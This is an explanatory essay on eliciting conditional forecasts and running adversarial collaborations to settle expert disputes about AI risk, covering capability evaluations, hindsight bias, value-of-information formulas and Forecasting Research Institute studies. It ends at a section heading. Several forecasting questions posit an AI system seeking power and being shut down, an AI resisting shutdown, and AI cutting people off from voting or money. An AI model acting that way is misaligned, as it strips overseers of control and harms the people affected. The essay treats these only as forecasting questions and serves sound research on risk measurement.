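# Stating in advance which AI test results would change risk estimates: conditional forecasts and adversarial collaboration

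## Why the same test result persuades one expert and not another

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In debates about AI risk, the term usually refers to tests of abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. Developers, governments and outside researchers run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a system, who gets access to it and which safeguards it needs. But experts who accept the same score and agree on how it was measured can still draw opposite conclusions about the risk. One proposed remedy is to ask them before the test how much each possible result would change their risk estimates, and to have those who disagree choose the test together. Both ideas come from older work in psychology and the social sciences, where researchers had long noticed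 how easily people explain a result after seeing it.

### What a score leaves open

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early account of such testing. It separates tests of whether a model can do harmful things from tests of whether it is inclined to do them, and lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and help with acquiring weapons. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. This assumption makes sense for a cautious developer, but it means that the test does not measure how many people would try to misuse the model or what would stop them.

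To fill that gap, evaluators use a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the system and by what route. According to *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, nobody can define a "dangerous capability" without one. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start with the decision that the test will inform, then specify the threat model, the capability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and finally the threshold at which that capability becomes dangerous. In their running example, a decision-maker worries about software developers at power plants and similar sites, who have inside access but no training in cyber-attack. The ability to move unnoticed between machines on the plant's network is critical here, but general programming skill is not, because these developers already have it.

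A threshold also needs a point of comparison. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets the threshold where access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". The improvement that access to an AI system causes in people's performance at a task is usually called uplift. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the system with people who do not. A benchmark score measures only the system's own performance, and a system can score very well while adding little for someone who already has a search engine and a textbook.

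Risk estimates can depend as much on safeguards as on the AI's capability. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to do a difficult piece of virology. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was then 1.25 per cent without new safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them.

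In an invented extension of the power-plant example, a system completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks that involve moving unnoticed through a simulated network. Ruth and Tomas both accept the figure. Before the test, both estimated a 0.4 per cent chance that an insider would use the system to black out a region within a year. Both based this on a one-in-three chance that the system could turn an ordinary developer into a capable attacker, which would make the yearly risk 1 per cent, and a two-in-three chance that it could not, which would make the risk 0.1 per cent.

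Ruth thinks a system without the skill would have scored far below 60. She judges the score four times as likely from a system that has the skill as from one that lacks it, so her probability that the system has it rises from one in three to two in three, and her risk estimate rises to 0.7 per cent. Tomas suspects that many of the tasks resemble published exercises that the system met in training. He thinks a skilled system would have passed 90, and that 60 is about the most a system could score from memory alone. He therefore judges the score four times as likely from a system without the skill, so his probability falls from one in three to one in nine, and his risk estimate falls to 0.2 per cent. If Tomas had believed that the plant's monitoring would catch the insider in either case, no score would have changed his risk estimate, because it would have been the same with or without the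 skill.

None of these reactions is unreasonable. Tomas's worry about memory is a common one, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a model may solve a task from memory if the task was in its training data. But he mentioned the figure of 90 only after he had seen the 60, so nobody, perhaps including Tomas, can now tell whether he held that view before.

Real disputes about AI partly fit this pattern. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised, AI specialists debated with superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Such forecasters became known through psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which did far better in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, than the agency had thought possible (Edge, 2015). *Why experts and forecasters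 disagree about AI risk*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the two groups' average estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent for the specialists and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters, with little convergence after long debate. Yet both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that "powerful AI" would exist by then. They differed on how abruptly change comes, how well people coordinate and how resilient the world is. Both groups would already expect tests to show that AI is becoming more capable.

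### What changes once the result is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, in Behavioral Scientist, illustrates it with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's 1949 review of a large study of American soldiers. Lazarsfeld listed the reverse of some of the study's findings as if they were the real results, and briefly explained why each was obvious. For example, he wrote that men from the countryside had been in better spirits in the army than men from cities because they were used to hardship. He then told readers that the study had found the opposite in every case.

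*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the classic experiment. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others were also told which outcome had occurred, and for most of them this information was false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts students thought mattered. The detail that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses seemed important to students who believed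 that the British had won, and much less so to those who believed that they had lost. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. A related experiment from 1977, in which people judged the results of scientific studies, is closer to the case of AI tests. The atlas's entry on it, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records one replication, a success with 608 participants and a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the whole field, reports hindsight bias in a wide variety of settings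 and finds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping people reconstruct what they thought earlier might reduce the bias, and a dated forecast does this directly.

Hindsight bias distorts memory and judgement unintentionally, but people can also reinterpret a result openly. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes experiments he ran with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, to settle a disagreement about attention. He would design a study, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she tested his theory in the same way, he did the same. He called the effect the "15 IQ point benefit". Before a test, it is hard to think of an addition to the theory that would accommodate an unwelcome result, so people concede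 that the result would count against it. Once the result is known, it is much easier to work back from it to a slightly amended theory.

So people may sincerely agree to a test and later sincerely disown it. An advance statement does not prevent this, but it lets others measure it. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's long study of political experts, reports that experts surprised by events changed their beliefs by less than their own earlier odds required. Foxes, Tetlock's name for those who drew on many ideas, made about 59 per cent of the required change. Hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, made 19 per cent, and in some exercises they changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Tetlock could calculate the required change only because the experts had given odds beforehand.

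### Pre-registration, and what it does not record

Scientists already address part of this problem with pre-registration. *The Preregistration Revolution* (2017) describes it as requiring researchers to state how they will analyse their data before they see it, so that a prediction can fail. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* adds that the record lets other scientists see whether an explanation survived its test or had to be revised afterwards.

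A stricter form also involves the critics. *Registered Reports*, by Nosek and Lakens, describes a journal issue for which reviewers judged proposals to repeat well-known studies before anyone had collected data, and the editors promised to publish the studies whatever the results. The editors invited at least one author of each original study to review the plan, if any were still alive. Reviewers who see only the design have to say what would make it a fair test, and can't yet look for flaws that explain away the result, a habit that Nosek and Lakens call "critiquing after the results are known".

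Preregistration seems to change what scientists publish. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research finding that papers published under an early form of registered report in parapsychology contained fewer statistically significant results than ordinary articles. Whether preregistration is necessary is disputed, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not depend on it. It also achieves little if nobody reads the registered plan. Collins, in *The preregistration halo*, discusses a paper whose authors said they had preregistered all their confirmatory tests, although the plan did not include the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title. The reviewers had apparently not compared the paper with the plan.

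Even a perfect registration binds only the people who run the study. Ruth and Tomas only read about the test, so the registered plan would not show what they believed beforehand. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed a way to record such beliefs. Researchers would post a description of a planned study on a public platform, and academics, policymakers and others would forecast its result. After the study, the forecasters would learn the result and could report in an optional second survey how their beliefs had changed. The three economists argued that critics could then no longer dismiss a finding as something everybody already knew, and that a study that found no effect would become interesting if most forecasters had expected one.

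DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts from the platform on 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well, though forecasters tended to overestimate the effects. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. In earlier work on how policymakers react to results, Vivalt and Aidan Coville found them more receptive to good news than to bad, as Vivalt describes in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*.

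These surveys mostly ask what a study will find. In disputes about AI risk, experts also need to be asked how likely the harm would be if the study found a given result. Tomas might have correctly forecast a score of 60 without anyone knowing what he would conclude from it.

### The protocol in five steps

Studies of AI risk have combined these parts in different ways, and few have used all of them. A full protocol would have the following steps.

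1. Choose the questions. Each participant gives a baseline forecast, a probability for the harmful event before assuming any test result, and then a conditional forecast, a probability for the same event on the assumption that a named result occurs. The difference between the two is the participant's stated update. A question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate is a crux.
2. Have opponents agree on the questions. A study that people who disagree design together, settling beforehand what would count for each side, is an adversarial collaboration, a practice that Kahneman championed in psychology.
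3. Fix the test and the threshold: which system, which tasks, what help the system may use, and what score counts. Gekker and colleagues want all disagreement about thresholds out in the open at this stage, because a dispute during the final assessment does far more damage.
4. Run the test, ask the same people for new forecasts, and compare each person's actual update with the stated one.
5. Attach a decision, so that a given result leads to a safeguard, a delay or a release that someone has promised in advance. Gekker and colleagues would have designers think about the decision first, since it determines what the test has to measure.

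Ruth and Tomas could agree at the third step, settling on 60 per cent as the threshold and accepting that the system had reached it, and still disagree about the danger.

The people who design such protocols hope to narrow the dispute. Had Ruth and Tomas compared conditional forecasts first, they would have found that they disagreed about how well a system could score from memory alone, and they could have asked for tasks that nobody had published. If the system then scored 60 on the new tasks, Tomas would have to raise his estimate or explain why he had not. But the dispute might instead move to a question they had not settled in advance. Tomas might accept the new score but point out that nobody was defending the simulated network. This may be an excuse of the kind Kahneman described or a sound objection that Tomas had not thought of before, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

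Kahneman expected this. The protocol he and his collaborators published required both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and it allowed each to propose another. A dispute that moves from memory to monitoring has made some progress if both sides stop arguing about memory and their estimates have moved closer together, but none if the estimates haven't changed and each new test brings a new objection.

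## How conditional forecasts work and how a good question is recognised

Nadia, a third invented expert, worries, like Ruth and Tomas, that an insider will use an AI system to black out a region within a year. Her baseline forecast is 0.4 per cent. Evaluators plan a harder test, which the system will either pass or fail. Nadia gives it a 10 per cent chance of passing and says a pass would raise her estimate to 2 per cent. She hasn't said what her estimate would be after a failure, but it can be calculated from these three numbers.

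### The arithmetic of a stated update

Picture 10,000 years like the coming one. Nadia's baseline means that 40 of them contain a blackout. The system passes in 1,000 of the years, and 2 per cent of those, or 20, contain a blackout. The other 20 blackouts must fall in the 9,000 years in which the system fails, so her forecast after a failure has to be 20 in 9,000, or about 0.22 per cent. In general,

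P(harm) = P(pass) × P(harm | pass) + P(fail) × P(harm | fail)

where P(harm | pass) is the probability of the harm on the assumption of a pass. The baseline is an average of the conditional forecasts, in which each counts in proportion to the chance of its result.

It follows that nobody can coherently expect a test to raise their estimate on average. Nadia has a one in ten chance of raising her estimate by 1.6 percentage points and a nine in ten chance of lowering it by about 0.18, and the two cancel out. An expert who says that a pass would be alarming and a failure would mean nothing contradicts herself. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI catastrophe. One sceptic, who had put the risk at one in 100 million, thought there was perhaps an even chance that the next seven years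 would change this forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then realised this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

The same counting limits how far a pass can raise Nadia's forecast. Suppose she thought a pass 20 per cent likely and still wanted to go to 2 per cent. Two per cent of 2,000 years is 40, which is every blackout she expects, so her forecast after a failure would have to be zero. If she thought a pass more likely than 20 per cent, her forecast after a failure would have to be negative. In general, a result can multiply an estimate by at most one divided by the probability of that result. Anyone who says a result would raise their estimate fivefold therefore implies that it has at most a one-in-five chance of happening, and someone who is 90 per cent sure of a pass can raise their estimate by at most a ninth. Experts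 on both sides may take new capability findings so calmly partly because they already expected them, and a finding they expected cannot coherently raise their estimates far.

A stated update also contains a belief about the past of a world in which the harm has occurred. Twenty of Nadia's 40 blackouts follow a pass, so if she learned only that there had been a blackout, she would have to think it 50 per cent likely that the system had passed. Her ordinary figure for a pass is 10 per cent. The ratio of 50 to 10 is five, the same as her update, as Bayes' theorem requires:

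P(harm | pass) / P(harm) = P(pass | harm) / P(pass)

The right-hand side is a form of likelihood ratio. (The textbook version divides by the chance of a pass in years without a blackout, which makes it 5.1 instead of 5 for a harm this rare.) An interviewer can use it to cross-check Nadia's numbers by asking her to imagine that the blackout has happened and to say how likely it is that the system had passed the test. If she answers 90 per cent, her update should have been ninefold, and she has to change one of her numbers.

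Researchers routinely make simpler checks of this kind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the baseline, the probability of the crux and the forecast if the crux occurred. They then calculated the forecast if the crux did not occur, and asked for a revision if it was negative. Of 647 sets of forecasts, the researchers dropped six that stayed incoherent and seven more that implied a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. That is a low failure rate, but forecasts can be coherent by luck and can still be badly wrong.

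### How much one person expects to learn

Nadia would learn a lot from a pass and a little from a failure. To compare this test with others, she needs one number that accounts for both results and how likely each is. That number is the value of information, which is how far she expects the answer to move her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it with the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The value of a question is how much a person expects knowing the answer to improve this score.

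Suppose someone moves from an old probability q to a new probability p. If p is right, the expected improvement in the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

With U for the harm in dispute and c for the crux, the value of information is this quantity for each answer, weighted by the chance of the answer:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

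A logarithmic scale measures changes in small risks better than percentage points do. Rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent and from 50 to 50.9 per cent are both 0.9 percentage points, but the first makes the harm ten times as likely, while the second barely changes its likelihood.

For Nadia, using natural logarithms, a pass is worth 0.0163 and a failure 0.0005, and the weighted sum is about 0.0021. To interpret that figure, she can compare it with the most she could learn. If an oracle told her whether the blackout would happen, the gain would be 0.0261. The test therefore offers her about 8 per cent of the maximum, which can be read as the share of her uncertainty that she expects the test to remove. People who start out nearly certain have little to learn, so the percentage also compares a sceptic with a worried expert more fairly than the raw value does.

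If Nadia's update stayed fivefold but the chance of a pass were only 1 per cent, the test's value would fall from 8 per cent of the maximum to about 0.6 per cent, because she would almost certainly see a failure, which would barely change her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues call events that would cause a big update but are very unlikely "red flags", and keep "crux" for questions that matter in expectation. In one of their examples, a worried participant starts at 25 per cent and thinks a crux 20 per cent likely. The participant would fall to 6.2 per cent if it occurred and rise to 29.7 per cent if it did not, which makes the question worth about 5 per cent of the maximum. In another, a sceptic starts at 1 per cent and also thinks a crux 20 per cent likely. The sceptic would rise to 3.37 per cent if it occurred and fall to 0.41 per cent if it did not. That question is worth a little over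 9 per cent of the maximum, so it leaves about nine-tenths of the uncertainty in place even though one answer would more than triple the sceptic's estimate.

In decision theory, value of information usually means the gain from being able to make a better choice. The measure here counts only how much beliefs change, so a question can score well even if no answer would change what anyone does. A red flag can also score badly even if it is easy to check for and missing it would be a disaster.

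### When both sides move and the gap widens

A question may be very informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. Anna and Bruno, another invented pair, disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. Anna gives a crux a 50 per cent chance of occurring, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent if the crux occurs and 10 per cent if it does not. Bruno gives the crux a 10 per cent chance, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 5.5 per cent if it occurs and 0.5 per cent if it does not. By the averaging rule, Anna's baseline is 20 per cent and Bruno's is 1 per cent.

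| | Now | If the crux occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Bruno | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
| Gap on the logarithmic measure | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

If the crux occurs, Bruno's risk estimate rises by a factor of 5.5 and Anna's by a factor of 1.5. Although both estimates move in the same direction, the gap between them grows from 19 to 24.5 points. Someone who tracked only the gap would wrongly conclude that the evidence had polarised them.

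Whether Anna and Bruno should expect the gap to shrink depends on how likely the crux is, which they also disagree about. Anna gives it a probability of one half, so her expected gap is half of 24.5 plus half of 9.5, or 17 points, which is 2 points smaller than the current gap. Bruno gives it one tenth, so his expected gap is a tenth of 24.5 plus nine-tenths of 9.5, or 11 points, which is 8 points smaller. A funder deciding whether to pay for the study would have to choose one of these estimates or average them.

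Rosenberg and colleagues split the difference. Their value of discrimination, which measures how far the answer to a question is expected to reduce the gap between two people, is

VOD = D(now) − [g × D(if c) + (1 − g) × D(if not c)]

D is the disagreement between two probabilities a and b, calculated as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). It is roughly what Anna would gain by switching to Bruno's view if he were right, plus what Bruno would gain by switching to Anna's if she were right. The compromise probability g comes from the geometric mean of their odds on the crux. Anna's odds are 1 to 1 and Bruno's are 1 to 9, so the geometric mean is 1 to 3, and g is 25 per cent. If the result is positive, the crux is "convergent", and the two should expect to disagree less after it. If the result is negative, the crux is "divergent".

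For Anna and Bruno, with base-10 logarithms, the value of discrimination is 0.12, or 44 per cent of their present disagreement. The bottom row of the table shows, less expectedly, that their disagreement on the logarithmic measure falls even if the crux occurs, from 0.26 to 0.21, although the gap in points grows. Anna goes from thinking the catastrophe 20 times as likely as Bruno does to thinking it about five and a half times as likely. Both descriptions are correct. A planner who multiplies probabilities by numbers of deaths will care about the points, while someone who wants to know whether two people have come to see the world more alike may prefer the logarithms. A claim that a test narrowed a dispute therefore needs to state which measure was used.

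The appendix to Rosenberg and colleagues gives an example of a question that has value of discrimination but no value of information to one of the two forecasters. Alice is 99 per cent sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will arrive, and Bob gives it 1 per cent. Both would put the chance of doom at 60 per cent if AGI arrived, but if it did not, Bob would say 0.4 per cent and Alice would still say 60. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero with AGI and about 1.5 without it. At a compromise probability of 50 per cent for AGI, the value of discrimination is about 0.52, or two-fifths of the current disagreement. The value of information to Alice is nil because neither answer changes her estimate, so all the expected convergence comes from Bob.

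The same researchers tried a variant that combines one side's conditional forecasts with the other side's probability for the crux. Bruno gives the crux only a 10 per cent chance, so he expects to learn little from it. If he used Anna's 50 per cent instead, he would expect to learn about four times as much. A difference that large means Anna expects Bruno to be surprised, and the two could bet on it.

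### Finding questions by interview

These formulas rank questions that somebody has already thought of. To find better questions for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023. The researchers found the experts through their funders and their own networks, and did not claim that the experts were typical. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 per cent, and only one put it below 1 per cent. The researchers added the superforecasters to make sure that low estimates were represented.

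Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question, whether AI would bring the human population below 5,000 before 2100. To build the first branch of the tree, the interviewee brainstormed events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by a certain date, often 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. They picked the best of these, made it more specific, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer then moved the date forward, to 2050 for example, and repeated the exercise assuming the first event had occurred, then did the same once more. Each interviewee could win 1,000 dollars if one of their questions turned out to be among the most valuable. The interviewers regretted not asking how likely each event was, because that probability is needed to calculate the value of information.

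Most of what the experts said was too vague to settle later. One interviewee proposed the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a term defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The question-writers asked instead whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90 per cent confident that such a system existed. Another interviewee imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of public life. The writers turned this into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. They also moved thresholds when an answer would otherwise have been nearly certain in advance, for the reason Nadia's 1 per cent test illustrates.

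The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction unlikely, rated each question in about a minute, then spent about 20 minutes apiece on a shortlist. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among later questions, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

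The new questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but they still offered the superforecasters on average only 1.2 per cent of the maximum value of information. The comparison also favoured the new questions. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, popular questions often matter in themselves, and the forecasting sites are not trying to find questions that would tell forecasters much about some other event.

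With so few raters, one person could also decide a question's rank. The scenario in which AI locks people out ranked first among the questions for 2030, with an average score of 3.55 per cent of the maximum. One superforecaster's answers gave it a score of 25 per cent. This person thought the scenario had only a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it did, so the scenario accounted for half of their original estimate. The other seven thought it much likelier but would hardly have changed their risk estimates. Three would not have changed them at all, and one would have lowered theirs. Without the one superforecaster, the average drops to about 0.5 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues defend the plain average because one outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible,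 but after correcting for multiple comparisons they found no significant difference between any two questions on the shortlist.

Eleven worried experts also rated random selections from the shortlist. Their ratings, expressed as percentages of the maximum value of information, often differed widely from the superforecasters' ratings.

| Question, with the year by which it resolves | Superforecasters | Experts |
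|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| AI systems buy goods or services on their own on a large scale (2030) | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Machines match human intelligence, a popular question from Metaculus (2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
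| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The question about machines matching human intelligence weakens the headline result somewhat. It scored below nearly all the new questions among the superforecasters, but third out of 13 among the experts. Only the superforecasters rated the full set of popular questions, so the ninefold advantage was measured only among sceptics, and nobody knows whether it would hold for people who are already worried.

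Timing is another difficulty. The experts' questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9 per cent of the maximum, against 0.63 per cent for those due by 2030. For these experts, the answers that would matter most arrive decades after people have to decide what to do about the systems now being built. A capability evaluation gives an answer in weeks but, on this evidence, would probably have a modest effect on what people believe about the end of the century. It could change a forecast about next year much more.

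Several results can arrive together, and updates from related questions overlap. To measure this overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the highest-rated questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 10.7 times the baseline if all four events happened and 0.3 times the baseline if none did. The average baseline had risen from 0.25 per cent in July 2023 to 0.94 per cent in the new survey. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five had not changed theirs.

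The method took more than 20 interviews, 75 carefully written questions and several rounds of surveys. To reduce this work, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking fewer questions per interview or using language models for part of the drafting. Colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them when the researchers drew up the shortlist, but they were poor substitutes. For the 2030 questions, their ratings ran opposite to those the experts later gave.

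### Where conditional forecasts can mislead

Nadia will see the system either pass or fail, so if it fails, nobody will find out whether she would really have moved her estimate to 2 per cent after a pass. Even if it passes, others can check only that she did as she said, not that 2 per cent was right. Forecasters become good at ordinary questions by seeing how their answers turn out, and Rosenberg and colleagues list the absence of such feedback among the reasons to doubt conditional forecasts. The best response is to collect many conditional forecasts. A person who states updates for 30 tests will see only one outcome of each and cannot choose which, so a habit of announcing large updates and making small ones will show up. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking their participants again from 2030, when the first questions resolve, and applying the method in fields where answers come sooner.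 Their institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the result is soon known.

Rare harms cause a worse problem. After the test in the earlier example, Ruth put the yearly risk of a blackout at 0.7 per cent and Tomas put it at 0.2 per cent. At a constant yearly risk, the chance of ten years without a blackout is about 93 per cent if Ruth is right and 98 per cent if Tomas is right. A decade without a blackout would therefore be almost no help in judging whose estimate was better. If the harm were human extinction, nobody could score the forecasts after it happened.

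Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others developed reciprocal scoring for questions like these. The organisers split skilled forecasters into two panels that can't communicate, ask each member to predict the other panel's median answer, and pay them according to how close they come. If everyone believes that the other panel is competent and trying equally hard, their best guess at its median is their own honest estimate of the risk. The organisers can score the forecasts immediately, without waiting to see whether the harm occurs. They can even score conditional forecasts whose condition is never met.

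But this rewards agreement with informed people, who can share a mistake. It also works badly during a dispute. If Ruth knows that most of the other panel think like Tomas, she earns more by writing 0.2 per cent than by writing what she believes, and the organisers lose the disagreement they wanted to study. It is safer to ask separately for each person's own forecast and their guess at the other camp's. The superforecasters in the *Conditional Trees* survey gave both, so they could predict the experts' forecasts without hiding their own beliefs.

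Another problem is that people can read the "if" in a conditional forecast in two ways. Suppose governments pass strict AI regulation by 2030. One person might lower their estimate of the risk because regulation makes AI safer, while another might raise it because governments would probably have acted only after something alarming. The first reads the condition causally, as a change to the world with everything else held fixed, and the second reads it as evidence about what kind of world this is. Rosenberg and colleagues believe, from the written discussions, that most of their participants read it as evidence, so they draw few conclusions about whether the participants thought the events themselves good or bad.

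A reader raised the same point when the Forecasting Research Institute summarised *Conditional Trees* on the Effective Altruism Forum. As he understood the figures, the experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if a particular warning shot occurred than if it did not. A warning shot here means a serious but limited AI incident. He accepted that such an incident would be a sign of more dangerous AI. But it might also frighten politicians and developers into acting, and he did not see why the experts were so confident that this would not be enough to offset the greater danger.

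The ambiguity is smaller for a capability evaluation, because running a test does not make the system more capable. But a published pass may still lead the developer to add safeguards, and Nadia's 2 per cent would then reflect both the bad news and her guess about that response. If she had said 0.5 per cent, she might have distrusted the test or trusted the developer, and each explanation would call for different follow-up questions. The remedy is to include the developer's response in the condition, as in the biosecurity survey in the previous section, where specialists were asked for one estimate with new safeguards and another without them.

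People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" A worried participant imagines a range of cases, including an AI holding out against powerful governments, and forecasts a large update. A sceptic imagines a minor lab incident that only technically fits the wording, and forecasts a small one. They seem to disagree about what the evidence would mean, but they might react identically to any actual incident. The question in the table about a capable and aligned system may have divided people in this way. If no such system existed by 2070, the worried experts would have raised their estimates by half on average, while the superforecasters would have lowered theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they pictured a world with no AGI of any kind.

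The time people spend on a conditional forecast can matter as much as the scenario they picture. In the 2023 collaboration, the worried group first spent about ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. It was one of their biggest red flags. When they later spent about an hour on it, their median forecast for an existential catastrophe on that condition was 17 per cent, lower than their initial average. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent, so the median is a poor guide to what any one member thought.

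Tighter definitions help, and so does dividing a result into grades. Nadia's 2 per cent is an average over all the ways the system might pass. She might think that a pass has a four in five chance of being narrow, which would justify only 1 per cent, and a one in five chance of being easy, which would justify 6 per cent. If the system then passes narrowly and she moves to 1 per cent, she has kept to her forecast, but anyone holding her to the stated 2 per cent would accuse her of backing away from it. Separate forecasts for a narrow and an easy pass would have prevented the dispute, though they require eliciting one more number for every test.

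## What happened when opponents chose the questions together

Interviews such as those behind *Conditional Trees* show what one person would find informative, but they do not commit that person's opponents to anything. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents have to agree on the questions. Psychologists and economists used this method in laboratory disputes for decades before anyone tried it on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

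### Rules from laboratory disputes

Kahneman took part in some of the early projects, including one on regret, published in 1998, and one on loss aversion, published in 2005. Loss aversion is the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. In 2003 he wrote that adversarial collaboration would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". The practice remained rare. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) describe a 2022 search in which they found only 18 projects, on subjects from goal-setting to parapsychology and consciousness.

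The rules for adversarial collaboration have become fairly standard. As Rosenberg and colleagues summarise them, each side first shows that it can describe the other's view without caricature, and a neutral umpire often enforces what the two sides agreed in advance. The scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed recommended signing something close to a contract before starting, preregistering the methods, and writing down every prediction and "conditional belief". One team had agreed at the outset to go ahead with the paper whichever side's model the data supported.

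Besides settling disputes over design, arbiters in the survey had paused heated meetings, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads, and kept busy people to their deadlines. One analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that her sympathies could not affect the outcome.

This approach requires a study that both sides can run. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so opponents in a dispute about AI risk can at most agree on which nearer-term events would count as evidence.

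### A tournament that left the disagreement unexplained

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the questions itself for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The questions covered nuclear and biological dangers as well as AI, and the institute gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments. After their debates, AI experts still put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the median AI expert's estimate was 12 per cent and the median superforecaster's was 2.13 per cent. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every extinction risk, and by far the most so about AI.

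The two groups often agreed about what would happen in the near future, so those expectations did not explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk. They differed by only five years on when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. Both dates turned out to be too late.

Some readers of the results suspected that the way the tournament was run had kept the groups from agreeing. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird's post-mortem described team discussion declining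 over the months. If these critics were right, a longer discussion with more expert participants should have brought the groups together.

### Eight weeks in 2023

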